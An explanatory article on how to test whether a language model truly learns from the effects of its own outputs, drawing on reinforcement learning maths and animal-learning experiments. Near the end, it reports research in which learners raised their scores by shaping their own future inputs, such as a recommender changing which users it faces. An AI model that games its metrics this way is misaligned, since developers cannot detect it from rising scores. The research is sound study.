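# Testing whether a language model learns from the consequences of its own outputs

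## The claim that a model learned from the effects of its own output

A learner learns from the consequences of its actions when what follows an action changes how it acts later. In early experiments, Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes that opened when the cat pulled a cord or pushed a pole. Over repeated trials, the cats made fewer useless movements and escaped faster. Researchers now claim something similar about language models, that after answering a question or writing code, a model does better later *because* of the effects of its own output. Improvement alone does not establish this claim, since repetition, extra text, helpful comments and chance can all produce the same improvement.

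In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model that can open files, run commands and edit a program) works through 200 reported bugs in a fixed order. For each bug, the agent writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code, and then sees whether the patched program passes a set of automated tests. The patch is the *output* and the test result is the *outcome*. The agent's pass rate is 40% over the first 100 bugs and 55% over the last 100. Researchers build similar sequences. For example, *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) arranges GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that users file against software projects, in chronological order, so that a coding agent meets them roughly as a developer on the project would have.

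### Four links

The sentence "the agent learned from the consequences of its patches" contains four separate claims.

1. The output caused the outcome. The tests passed or failed because of this patch, and a different patch could have had a different result.
2. The outcome reached the model, as text in its prompt or as a number in a training step.
3. The outcome changed the model or its prompt.
4. That change improved later performance.

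Logs can mostly settle the middle two claims, because they show whether the test result entered the prompt and whether the agent's notes or the model's parameters changed afterwards. The first and last claims concern what would have happened otherwise, which logs don't record. A test may have passed before the agent changed the code, or failed because a network connection timed out, in which case the patch didn't affect the result. Psychologists call an outcome *contingent* when its probability depends on the action, and they measure that dependence as the difference between the outcome's probability with and without the action. Similarly, a note such as "run the formatter first" can be in the prompt for a hundred tasks without affecting what the agent does.

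Most published work does not separate these steps. *S3Gym* (2026) notes that earlier studies of agents that reuse their own experience each tend to examine one mechanism in one setting. That makes it hard to tell whether success or failure comes from the experience collected, how it is interpreted, or how the system incorporates it.

### Weights and context

The meaning of "changed the model or its prompt" depends on where the change is stored. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is, given the text before it. Training changes these numbers. If a developer trains the coding agent on its test results and it improves, it has learned in its weights, and the improvement remains after someone clears every prompt and file of notes.

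Learning in context does not change the model's parameters. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) explains that this can work because an agent's behaviour depends on both its parameters and its prompt, so a new prompt is enough to produce new behaviour. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to fill the prompt, using 20 newly written text games whose rules the player has to discover. One method pastes in the complete record of earlier episodes. Another, Reflexion, has the model write short lessons after each episode and includes them in later ones. A third, Agent Workflow Memory, keeps only reusable procedures from successful episodes. In all three, deleting the stored text returns the agent to its starting point. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) treats this as a limitation, since much of the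 acquired ability is then in the software around the model rather than in the model itself.

Claims about learning in training and learning in context can be mistaken for different reasons. In training, the outcome is usually a single number that scales an adjustment to the model's weights. In context, the outcome is text that appears alongside other text, such as the agent's code, the error message and the task description, and any of this text might be what helps.

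### A reward-weighted update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a basic rule for turning outcomes into changes of the weights. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $R(x,y)$ for the reward, here 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. In the notation that Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use for language models, one update is

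$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$, and $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The gradient term at the end is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more probable. The baseline, $b$, is a reference level for the reward. The update makes the patch more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that difference the advantage.

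With a baseline of 0.4, a passing patch has an advantage of +0.6 and a failing one has an advantage of −0.4. In practice, the baseline is often the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. If the agent writes five patches for one bug and two pass, each passing patch has a baseline of 0.25, because one of the other four passed, and an advantage of +0.75. Each failing patch has a baseline of 0.5, because two of the other four passed, and an advantage of −0.5. If all five pass or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

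Subtracting a baseline does not alter the average update, provided that $b$ does not depend on the response it is compared with. The proof is short. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

and a constant times zero is zero. What the baseline does is reduce the scatter of individual updates around their average.

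The same algebra covers a reward that ignores the output. If a coin toss replaces the test result, the average update is zero because the toss, like the baseline, is independent of $y$. Single updates still change the model, and when the coin comes up heads, the parameters move towards whatever patch the agent wrote. The training log would therefore record rewards and weight changes even though no patch influenced its reward. The zero average holds only for the plain rule. Training systems commonly truncate or clip part of the calculation to keep it stable, and Han and Hu show that adding the same constant to every reward can then alter the expected update.

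### Other ways to get from 40% to 55%

An agent's performance could rise over time because of easier tasks, drift, extra attempts or luck, even if the agent never changed. A rising performance curve alone does not show that a change in the agent improved its later performance.

Perhaps the last hundred bugs were simply easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that a rising reward curve is a reliable sign of learning only when the tasks are equally hard. Their benchmark puts agents through six long task sequences, each with a hidden regularity to discover, and runs the same system on every task twice: once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. The gain on task $t$ is

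$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{fresh start}}.$$

Anything that makes a task easy or hard for that system appears in both terms and cancels out. Of the six sequences, the one set in a single codebase is closest to the coding agent's situation, and in it the top-ranked system's two curves nearly coincide. A reader with only the first curve could have interpreted any rise in it as learning.

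Drift is a change in the surroundings over time. For example, if a maintainer relaxes an unreliable test or the provider swaps in a newer version of the model, a patch that would have failed at task 20 can pass at task 180. Williams had to assume there was no drift to state his result, because the expected reward for given weights is fixed only if the environment produces inputs and rewards in the same way throughout. Drift can also hide learning. Halfway through one of the sequences that Asawa and colleagues built, a database migration renames tables and reformats columns. An agent that had learned the old layout well may do worse for a while, so a flat or falling curve doesn't prove that the agent learned nothing.

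If the coding agent starts submitting a second and third patch whenever the first one fails, the extra attempts alone could raise its score substantially. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the results of running coding agents ten times each on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used test set. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the issues on a single attempt and 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough. The attempts were independent and no information passed between them, so this rise of 18.5 points involved no learning, yet it is larger than the coding agent's rise of 15 points.

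Repeated attempts within a conversation show something similar. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let models try each problem up to ten times. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 points when the models received no comments on their failures, 24.7 points when they wrote their own comments, and 36.9 points when the comments came from the best available teacher model. On each of the four problem sets, retrying without comments produced roughly half the gain that the best teacher's comments did. Even a retry without comments provides a little information, because the exchange stops once the checker accepts an answer, so a model asked to try again can infer that its last answer was wrong.

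By luck alone, an agent with the same 47.5% chance of success on every task would show a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, between its first and second hundred tasks about once in 25 sequences. That is unlikely but quite possible, and the figure assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of bugs from one project. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the gap between the lowest and highest scores from runs of an identical agent on the same 500 issues was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and that turning off random sampling did not remove the variation.

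The remaining two explanations accept that the prompt changed and that the change helped. They dispute what the outcome had to do with it.

One alternative explanation is that the prompt filled up with text that merely resembles the task. A few pages about this kind of code may bring out knowledge that the model already had from its original training, whether or not any patch ever passed. Li and colleagues wrote new games because, on a familiar task, nobody can tell a newly learned rule from a recovered one. This explanation leaves the third link unproved, namely that the *outcome* produced the useful change in the prompt. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested a version of it with agents that build machine-learning models. Each agent began every task in a fresh session, with notes from its earlier, related tasks in one condition, notes from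 an unrelated series of tasks in another, and no notes in the third. For two of the four models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved the final result over no notes about as much as the related ones did. Relevance did matter for the first solution, which was better with the related notes for three of the models, by 2.6 to 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Those models then scored lower, however, on how early they found good solutions. The comparison used one short series of forecasting tasks, and Qin and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so the results are a reason for caution but not a reliable measure of the effect.

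An error message can also contain a hint that doesn't depend on the agent's output. Suppose a failing test prints the name of the function that the project expects, and the agent copies the name into its notes and does better from then on. Any failing patch would have produced the same message, including a patch by someone else. The log therefore shows the result arriving, the notes changing and the pass rate rising, but it doesn't show that the useful part of the result depended on what the agent wrote. The teacher comments in the mathematics experiment raise a stronger form of this problem, since a comment can explain the error or even give away the answer. Cupiał and colleagues withheld the solutions from the teachers in their main condition because smaller models tended to leak them.

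### What a second curve adds

A learning curve plots the pass rate against position in the sequence. Genuine learning and all six alternative explanations can produce the same 40% and 55% pass rates. Running more tasks would make luck less plausible but wouldn't help rule out the other five alternatives. To distinguish among the explanations, an experimenter needs another experimental arm in which they predict different curves.

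The obvious control is to erase the agent's memory between tasks. In the text games, the model Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points between its early and late episodes when it had the full record of earlier play, and 0.3 points when it had none. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with the record and lost 5.1 without it. Easier games or drift would have raised scores in both conditions, so they do not explain the difference. However, the comparison does not identify which part of the record helped, because the record contained the moves, the replies to them, the scores and a good deal of text about the game.

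The answer can also depend on what the experimenter plots. Qin and colleagues compared agents that kept their whole session from task to task with agents that started afresh. Averaged over five models, the agents that kept their session were 24.0 points ahead a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. Once the analysis also accounted for the head start and the quality of the first working solution, no model kept an advantage. The retained session had mostly led to a quicker or better start, which is useful but might come from reusing old code as easily as from learning what had worked.

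Neither comparison tests the first link, because erasing the memory removes the outcomes along with everything else. Testing that link alone requires two learners that receive the same rewards, but only one learner's answers can affect its rewards. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) sets up such a pair using two copies of one language model.

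## Outcomes that depend on the output, and other kinds of feedback

The usual symbol for the measure of contingency is ΔP. For an outcome $o$ and an output $a$,

$$\Delta P = P(o\mid a)-P(o\mid \text{not }a).$$

*A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency* (Scott, 1982) traces the measure to experiments that Robert Rescorla ran on rats in the late 1960s. When electric shocks came only during a tone, the rats later pressed a food lever less while the tone sounded, which is a sign of fear. When shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, the rats showed no fear of it, although many shocks had coincided with it. Most researchers who studied actions instead of signals kept the formula and replaced the tone with the action.

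Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question and receives a reward with probability .9 after answer A and .1 after any other answer. For answer A, ΔP is .9 − .1 = .8. If the reward comes with probability .5 after every answer, ΔP is 0. A model that picks A half the time collects a reward on half of its attempts in both cases, so the number of rewards does not reveal whether they depend on the answer. (Once the model starts to favour A, its reward rate rises in the first case only. Researchers use a yoked control, in which one learner receives the rewards that another earned, to keep the totals equal.)

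ΔP also appears directly in the reward-weighted update. Let A and B be the only two answers, let $p$ be the probability of A, and let a single parameter $z$ set that probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward probabilities after each answer. The average REINFORCE update follows the slope of that expected reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha\,p(1-p)(r_A-r_B) = \alpha\,p(1-p)\,\Delta P.$$

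When ΔP is .8, the average step is 0.2α if the model gives both answers equally often, but only about 0.008α if it already gives one of them 99% of the time. A contingency therefore has little effect on a learner that rarely tries the alternative. Similarly, Scott notes that a rat responding on every trial never finds out what happens when it doesn't respond, whatever the experimenter has programmed.

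ΔP for an output $a$ also depends on what the model outputs when it doesn't output $a$. Suppose answer A earns a reward with probability .9, answer B with probability .5, and answer C with probability .1. ΔP for A is then .4 if the model's other answers are all B, and .8 if they are all C, even though the reward probabilities are the same in both cases. Comparing two named outputs is clearer.

### Setting the output instead of watching it

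Even with two named outputs, a difference in observed frequencies may have nothing to do with the outputs. The causal question is what would happen if someone set the output to $a$ or to $b$, whatever the model was inclined to write. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this difference is

$$P(o\mid do(a)) - P(o\mid do(b)).$$

Suppose the coding agent adds explanatory comments to some of its patches. Comments don't run, so they cannot affect the tests. But the agent comments more often when it finds a bug easy to understand, adding comments to 80 of 100 patches for easy bugs and 20 of 100 for hard ones. Patches for easy bugs pass 80% of the time and patches for hard bugs 20%, with or without comments. Of the 100 patches with comments, 64 + 4 = 68 pass. Of the 100 without, 16 + 16 = 32 pass. The observed ΔP is .36, while the interventional difference is zero.

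Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose a slower, more careful way of writing patches raises the pass rate by ten points on every bug, and the agent uses it on 20 of the easy bugs and 80 of the hard ones. Its careful patches then pass 42% of the time and its ordinary patches 68%, so ΔP for the careful method is −.26 even though the method helps on every bug.

The interventional difference is easier to measure in language models than in animals. A model samples its response to a fixed prompt at random, and the random draw doesn't depend on how hard the bug is. If researchers sample many responses to one prompt and run the tests on each in the same environment, the difference in pass rates between two responses is causal. If they pool responses to different prompts, the difference can also reflect how hard each bug is, because difficulty affects both the response and the test result.

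Sampling allows a fair comparison of whole responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single feature. Among ten patches for the same bug, those with comments may also have better code. To find out what the comments do, a researcher has to add or delete them in one patch and run the tests on both versions.

### Closeness in time

An outcome can come right after an action without depending on it. Psychologists call this closeness in time *contiguity*, and for decades many of them thought it was all that learning required. Skinner (1948) argued for this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* with a simple experiment. A feeder on a timer offered hungry pigeons food for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of eight birds developed a habit clear enough for two observers to agree on every instance. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage,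 another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

On Skinner's account, a bird does more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. Because a learner meets only a sample of outcomes, the ΔP it experiences is often nonzero even when the programmed ΔP is zero. For example, if two answers each earn a reward half the time and a model tries each one five times, the observed reward rates will differ by 40 percentage points or more in about a third of cases.

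Later experiments gave reasons to doubt that such accidents explain the pigeons' behaviour. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what birds did in each second between feedings. Four of their pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals. Just after eating, the birds did things such as circling or flapping their wings. Towards the end of the interval, almost all of them pecked at the wall with the food opening until the food came. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers made food depend on pecking a key. Scott adds that pecking took over even though other actions had coincided with food more often early in training.

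Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested more directly whether accidental pairings with food sustain behaviour. They taught two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave them free food every 15 seconds. If accidental pairings were enough, the trained action should have survived, since each bird was most often doing it when food arrived. Instead, it declined quickly in all four birds, which ended up stepping, bumping and bobbing their heads along the food wall, much as birds without this training did. In another experiment, Timberlake and Lucas stopped the food for 12 sessions and then brought it back. The birds returned to their old habit, whereas Skinner had seen a bird pick up a new one after such a break.

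Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food mostly brings out parts of a pigeon's ordinary food-seeking behaviour. They did find some effects of past rewards, since the birds that had learned to turn moved around more than the others. Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. But the dispute is mainly over what causes the behaviour, not whether it occurs, and a lecture demonstration cannot settle that.

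Free rewards can therefore change behaviour in at least two ways, even though they don't depend on it. They can happen to follow a behaviour and so reinforce it, or they can bring out something the learner was already disposed to do. An experiment on contingency has to include rewards in its comparison condition, because otherwise both effects would occur only in the condition where rewards depend on behaviour.

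### Free outcomes and cancelled outcomes

If contiguity were enough, adding free rewards should not weaken an action that still earns rewards as often as before. Hammond (1980) tested this in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, using 57 thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. He divided each session into one-second units and set one probability of reward for seconds with a press and another for seconds without.

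Scott reports that in Hammond's first experiment, a second with a press had a .05 chance of producing water and a second without a press had none. Hammond then raised the chance without a press to .05 as well, which brought the contingency (ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities) from .05 to zero. Pressing still led to water as often and as promptly as before, but waiting now worked equally well. All the rats pressed much less, although they didn't stop altogether. In a second experiment, some rats moved to a schedule on which only *not* pressing could bring water, and their pressing fell much further than it did at zero contingency. Hammond also compared a zero contingency with a weakened one, in which the chance of water was .12 with a press and .08 without. Pressing dropped more at zero, but the response rates of the two groups overlapped considerably.

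Researchers call this manipulation contingency degradation. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a version in which each participant experiences two values of ΔP. Participants tilt a vending machine to the left or right, and each direction releases its own snack with probability .2. One of the snacks also drops with probability .2 when the participant does nothing for a second, so its ΔP is 0 while the other's is .2, even though both actions are rewarded equally often.

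Some procedures with the same name change more than the contingency. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026), trained mice no longer got food by pressing a lever, and food instead arrived at random about every 80 seconds. After eight days they pressed less but visited the food tray as often as before. The presses had lost their reward as well as their advantage, so the decline could partly be ordinary extinction, in which an action fades because it is no longer rewarded. The same choice arises with language models. Rewarding every answer at .9 keeps the reward for answer A the same and removes only its advantage, whereas rewarding every answer at .5 also lowers the reward for A. The average reward-weighted update is zero in both cases, but a list of past results in the model's prompt would look quite different.

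One objection to Hammond's result is that rats with free water are less thirsty. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, reviews evidence that partly answers it. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When they gave the rats one of the foods for free, the rats cut back on the action that earned it and kept up the other. General fullness would have reduced both. However, Blaisdell also describes rats that ate their fill of one flavour and then worked less for that flavour in particular, so a free reward could still reduce responding by making rats want that reward less.

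In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) controlled for satiety by matching the total reward between two groups of mice. The mice did not have to act to get water. One odour, A, preceded water 75% of the time, and the mice learned to lick in anticipation when they smelled it. A second odour meant no water, and on the remaining 40% of trials nothing happened. The researchers then added water to three quarters of those empty trials. One group got this water without warning, while for the other a new odour, C, preceded it. In both groups the chance of water without odour A rose from 0 to .5, so ΔP fell from .75 to .25. Only the mice that got water without warning licked less to odour A. Satiety cannot explain this difference, because both groups drank the same amount.

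But ΔP can't either, because it was .25 in both groups. Qian and colleagues explain the result by what the mice expected between trials. Unannounced water leads the mice to expect more while they wait, so odour A is less of an improvement, while announced water doesn't change what they expect while waiting. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this explanation and proposes that the mice treated A and C as related cues, which protected what they had learned about A. On either account, ΔP describes how the experimenter arranged the outcomes but doesn't determine how much a learner will change. That also depends on what else the learner could connect the outcomes with, which for a language model includes everything in the prompt.

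Under an omission schedule, an action cancels the reward it seems to be aimed at. Blaisdell explains that a response that depends on its consequences should fade under omission, while a response that a signal triggers automatically should persist. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit a key shortly before giving pigeons food and cancelled the food if the bird pecked the key. Staddon and Simmelhag recount that the birds kept pecking. In the first of these experiments, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014), only one pigeon collected more than 90% of the available food.

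*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) used a comparison to show that the contingency affects even birds that keep pecking. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key made no difference, and the two keys were paired with food equally often. All eight pigeons pecked the white key substantially more, and they preferred it when both were lit. When the researchers swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted too. The birds had learned something from the cancelled food, but not enough to overcome the tendency to peck. Similarly, a language model that keeps writing a kind of patch that fails may be learning from the failures but not enough to overcome a strong habit, and a researcher would need a comparison condition to tell.

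### What altering the feedback can reveal

After an output, a model may receive a result that the output caused or many other kinds of feedback. Researchers can test what the model does with any of these by flipping the feedback (a pass becomes a fail), randomising it (each output gets another output's feedback) or removing it. The table shows the expected effect on later performance if the model uses the feedback in the obvious way.

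| Feedback | Does it depend on the model's output? | Flipped | Randomised | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the model's own output | Yes | Model moves towards outputs that fail | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Noncontingent reward | No | No change in what it favours | No change | No change, unless the presence of rewards matters |
| Correct answer supplied | No | A wrong answer in its place does harm | Answers to other tasks help little | Gain disappears |
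| Critic's comment | Partly | Harm, if the model trusts the critic | Only general advice still helps | Gain falls to that of retrying alone |
| Another agent's result | No | Model copies methods that fail | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Bare request to retry | Only if it follows failures | Model retries correct answers and keeps wrong ones | Extra attempts still help somewhat | Gain from extra attempts disappears |

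Suppose a model is rewarded with probability .9 after answer A and .1 after any other answer. Flipping the reward changes these probabilities to .1 and .9, so ΔP goes from .8 to −.8 and the average weight update reverses direction. If the probability is .9 after *every* answer, flipping the reward lowers it to .1 but leaves ΔP at zero. The effect of flipping is less certain for text in a prompt, because a model may disregard a label that contradicts what it already knows. Experiments with flipped and random rewards in prompts have to allow for this.

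The three alterations have nearly the same effect whether the feedback is the model's own result, a supplied answer or another agent's result. If flipping test results ruins a coding agent's performance, the agent was using the information in them, but it would have used the same information about somebody else's patch. None of the alterations in the last three columns tests whether the model's output caused the feedback. To test that, a researcher has to change the output and see whether the feedback changes, or give the same feedback to a learner that had no part in producing it.

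A critic's comment may or may not depend on the model's output. "You divided by zero in the third step" depends on what the model wrote, while "remember to check the case where n is even" may suit any attempt at the problem. A test can distinguish the two by pairing each attempt with a comment on a *different* attempt at the same problem. If the mismatched comments help as much as the matched ones, they were hints about the problem. The olympiad mathematics experiment of Cupiał and colleagues showed that removing comments altogether doesn't eliminate the gain, because the model still gets to try again.

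A request to retry, with no other feedback, is a sign that the answer was wrong only if it is given solely after wrong answers. A model that is asked to retry after every answer just gets another attempt, which may raise its score on the current problem, but there is no reason to expect a better first attempt at the next one.

### An error message that states the fix

A failing test that prints the name of the expected function is a hard case for the definition of contingency. For example, an agent might name its function `parse_dates` and get a message that the test could not find a function called `parse_date`. The agent's own patch caused the message, but the message also contained the correct name.

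Whether the message is contingent on the patch depends on which two patches a researcher compares. The probability of the message is 0 for a patch that contains `parse_date` and 1 for any patch that doesn't, so comparing one of each shows the strongest possible contingency. Comparing two patches that both lack the function shows no contingency, even if one is nearly right and the other is nonsense. The useful part of the message, the correct name, is also the same for every patch that triggers it.

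A message that gives the agent an instruction could help a fresh agent that has written nothing just as much. If it does, the first agent's attempt was a way of obtaining the instruction, and the improvement is no evidence that the agent needed to act in order to learn. By contrast, a message that reports an undefined variable on line 14 of the agent's patch is useless to anyone who doesn't have that patch, and a different mistake would have produced different text. Under the interventional definition, both messages are outcomes caused by the agent's output. Establishing that cause doesn't settle whether the model then learned from having failed or from being told the answer.

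A researcher can often vary the verdict in a feedback message separately from the rest of the text. An agent that improves after seeing only "failed" has to work out for itself what to change. If it improves only when the message includes the name of the missing function, the improvement comes from being told what to fix.

### A forecast that makes itself true

For a forecast, "the outcome" can mean either the event or the forecaster's score. Suppose it rains on 60% of days and a model earns a reward for each correct forecast. Forecasting rain earns a reward with probability .6 and forecasting a dry day with probability .4, so the reward has a ΔP of .2. Rain has a ΔP of zero, because it is equally likely whatever the model forecasts. The model can therefore learn from the consequences of its forecasts without influencing the weather.

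Suppose the model forecasts whether a product will sell out, and shoppers read the forecast. If the model predicts a sell-out, shoppers hurry to buy and the product sells out with probability .8. If it predicts that stock will last, the probability of a sell-out is .3. The event therefore depends on the forecast, with a ΔP of .5. The reward depends on the forecast much less, because predicting a sell-out is correct 80% of the time and predicting that stock will last is correct 70% of the time, a difference of .1.

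Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of predictions that change what they predict. In their notation, a predictor with parameters $\theta$ faces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on those same parameters, and its true expected loss is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(Z;\theta)\bigr].$$

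They distinguish a predictor that minimises this quantity from one that is merely *stable*, meaning that it is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable point under certain conditions, chiefly that the loss is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to the predictions. That point may not have the lowest loss.

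The sell-out forecaster has two stable points. It is right 70% of the time if it always predicts that stock will last, and 80% of the time if it always predicts a sell-out. In either case, retraining on its own data favours the forecast it already makes. A forecaster that always predicts that stock will last never produces the data that would show sell-out predictions to be more accurate, which is the same problem as the rat that never stops pressing. A forecaster that samples both answers and learns from rewards will, on average, drift towards predicting sell-outs. It improves because its output causes the outcome, so by the interventional definition it has learned from consequences. However, it has learned to bring about a more predictable event, which the developer may not have wanted and could not detect from a rising accuracy score.

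*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when learners start to exploit their influence over their own future inputs. Many training methods treat incoming data as fixed, so a model may affect its future inputs without being rewarded for it. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer layer of learning, which selects among learners by their performance over longer periods, could reveal the incentive to exploit this influence. In a simulated recommendation system, strong learners trained this way improved their scores partly by changing which users they faced. As a remedy, the researchers tested rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that each mostly received inputs shaped by other learners. The learners still received data and rewards, but they no longer benefited from the changes they made to their surroundings.

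## The yoked control and its known bias

A yoked control gives two learners the same outcomes but lets only one learner influence them. The experimenter pairs animals and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair is the leader and which is the partner. The leader's actions earn outcomes under some rule, such as one food pellet per lever press. Whenever the leader earns a pellet, the partner gets one too, whatever it is doing. The partner may also have a lever, but pressing it does nothing. Afterwards, the experimenter compares the two animals, preferably on a new task that is the same for both.

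By then, both animals have received the same number of pellets at the same times. Pressing has a positive ΔP for the leader, but the interventional difference is zero for the partner, because making the partner press would not change its chance of a pellet. (Pellets can still coincide with the partner's presses if both animals tend to press at the same moments, such as just after a light comes on.) Leaders can do better than partners across many pairs even when no animal has learned anything, so that result does not show that the contingency helped them. The comparison also cannot distinguish a gain by the leaders from a loss by the partners.

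### Three groups of dogs

In the best-known yoked experiment, the outcome was the end of an electric shock. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped each of 16 dogs into a cloth hammock and gave it 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Eight of the dogs could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads, and otherwise it stopped after 30 seconds. The other eight, the yoked dogs, had the same panels, but pressing them had no effect. A third group of eight dogs skipped this stage.

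A day after the shocks, the dogs went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The untreated dogs had the same test. On each of ten trials, the lights went out and a shock began ten seconds later. The shock ended only when the dog jumped the barrier or the trial reached 60 seconds. A dog that jumped before the shock began avoided it.

| Group | Mean time to jump | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
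|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

A week later, Seligman and Maier retested the six yoked dogs that had failed, giving each dog ten more trials, and five of them failed every trial. They proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end whether or not they responded, which is a ΔP of zero, and so had no reason to try. This became known as *learned helplessness*.

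Accidental reinforcement, Skinner's explanation for his pigeons' habits, could also explain why the dogs failed to escape. If shocks often ended while a dog was making a particular movement, the dog may have learned to repeat that movement, which then got in the way of jumping. Seligman and Maier thought this unlikely because dogs paralysed by a drug during inescapable shocks also failed to escape later.

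Two features of the procedure make the comparison less exact than the table suggests. On each trial, every yoked dog received a shock of the escape group's average duration for that trial, rather than the duration for one particular escape dog. Each yoked dog therefore received 226 seconds of shock in total, while individual escape dogs could have received more or less. Seligman and Maier also discarded two escape dogs for not learning to end the shocks, but had no equivalent reason to discard a yoked dog.

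They tested one of the two discarded dogs in the box 48 hours later, and it escaped normally. This is weak reassurance, because in an earlier experiment the effect of inescapable shock had disappeared after 48 hours. But even if both dogs had failed, that would have made 2 failures out of 10 in the escape group, against 6 out of 8 in the yoked group, so the discards do not explain the result. A researcher who trains language models risks the same bias if they drop runs that fail to learn, but only in the arm with contingent rewards.

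### Harm to one learner or benefit to the other

The original explanation was that the yoked dogs were the ones that had changed. In a later review, *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) still attributed the failures to the uncontrollability of the shocks. They eventually decided that this explanation was backwards, and in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) revised the theory using neuroscientists' later findings about the mechanism.

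Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) summarise the newer account in *From helplessness to controllability*. Prolonged shock is enough to produce passivity and fear, because it strongly activates serotonin-releasing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem. If the animal can end the shock by responding, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this control and dampen the brainstem's reaction. On this account, the leaders learned something that protected them, while the yoked dogs' passivity was an unlearned reaction to shock.

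Comparing only the leader and its partner cannot distinguish these explanations, because it shows only the difference between their scores. Suppose the leader, a language model trained on contingent rewards, scores 60% on a new test and its yoked partner scores 50%. If the untrained model scores 50%, the contingent rewards helped. If the untrained model scores 60%, the contingent rewards made no visible difference and the noncontingent rewards did harm. If it scores 55%, the contingent rewards helped and the noncontingent rewards did harm. The experiment therefore needs a third, untreated group. Psychologists call this arrangement of controlling, yoked and untreated groups the *triadic design*.

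Experiments with rats show why a third group, given no shocks, can matter. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats received escapable shocks, inescapable shocks or no shocks before a test in which they had to jump up to escape. The inescapably shocked rats failed, but so did the unshocked rats, so this test showed no impairment from the shocks. When the test instead required three presses of a bar, the unshocked rats escaped well and the inescapably shocked rats did not.

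The third group is necessary, but it may not show which explanation is right. In the dog experiment, the leaders did about as well as the untreated dogs, and the yoked dogs did much worse. One would expect this result if only uncontrollable shock does damage, but also if all shock does damage and control cancels it. Maier and Seligman had untreated dogs from the beginning, but it was evidence from the brain that separated the two accounts and changed their minds.

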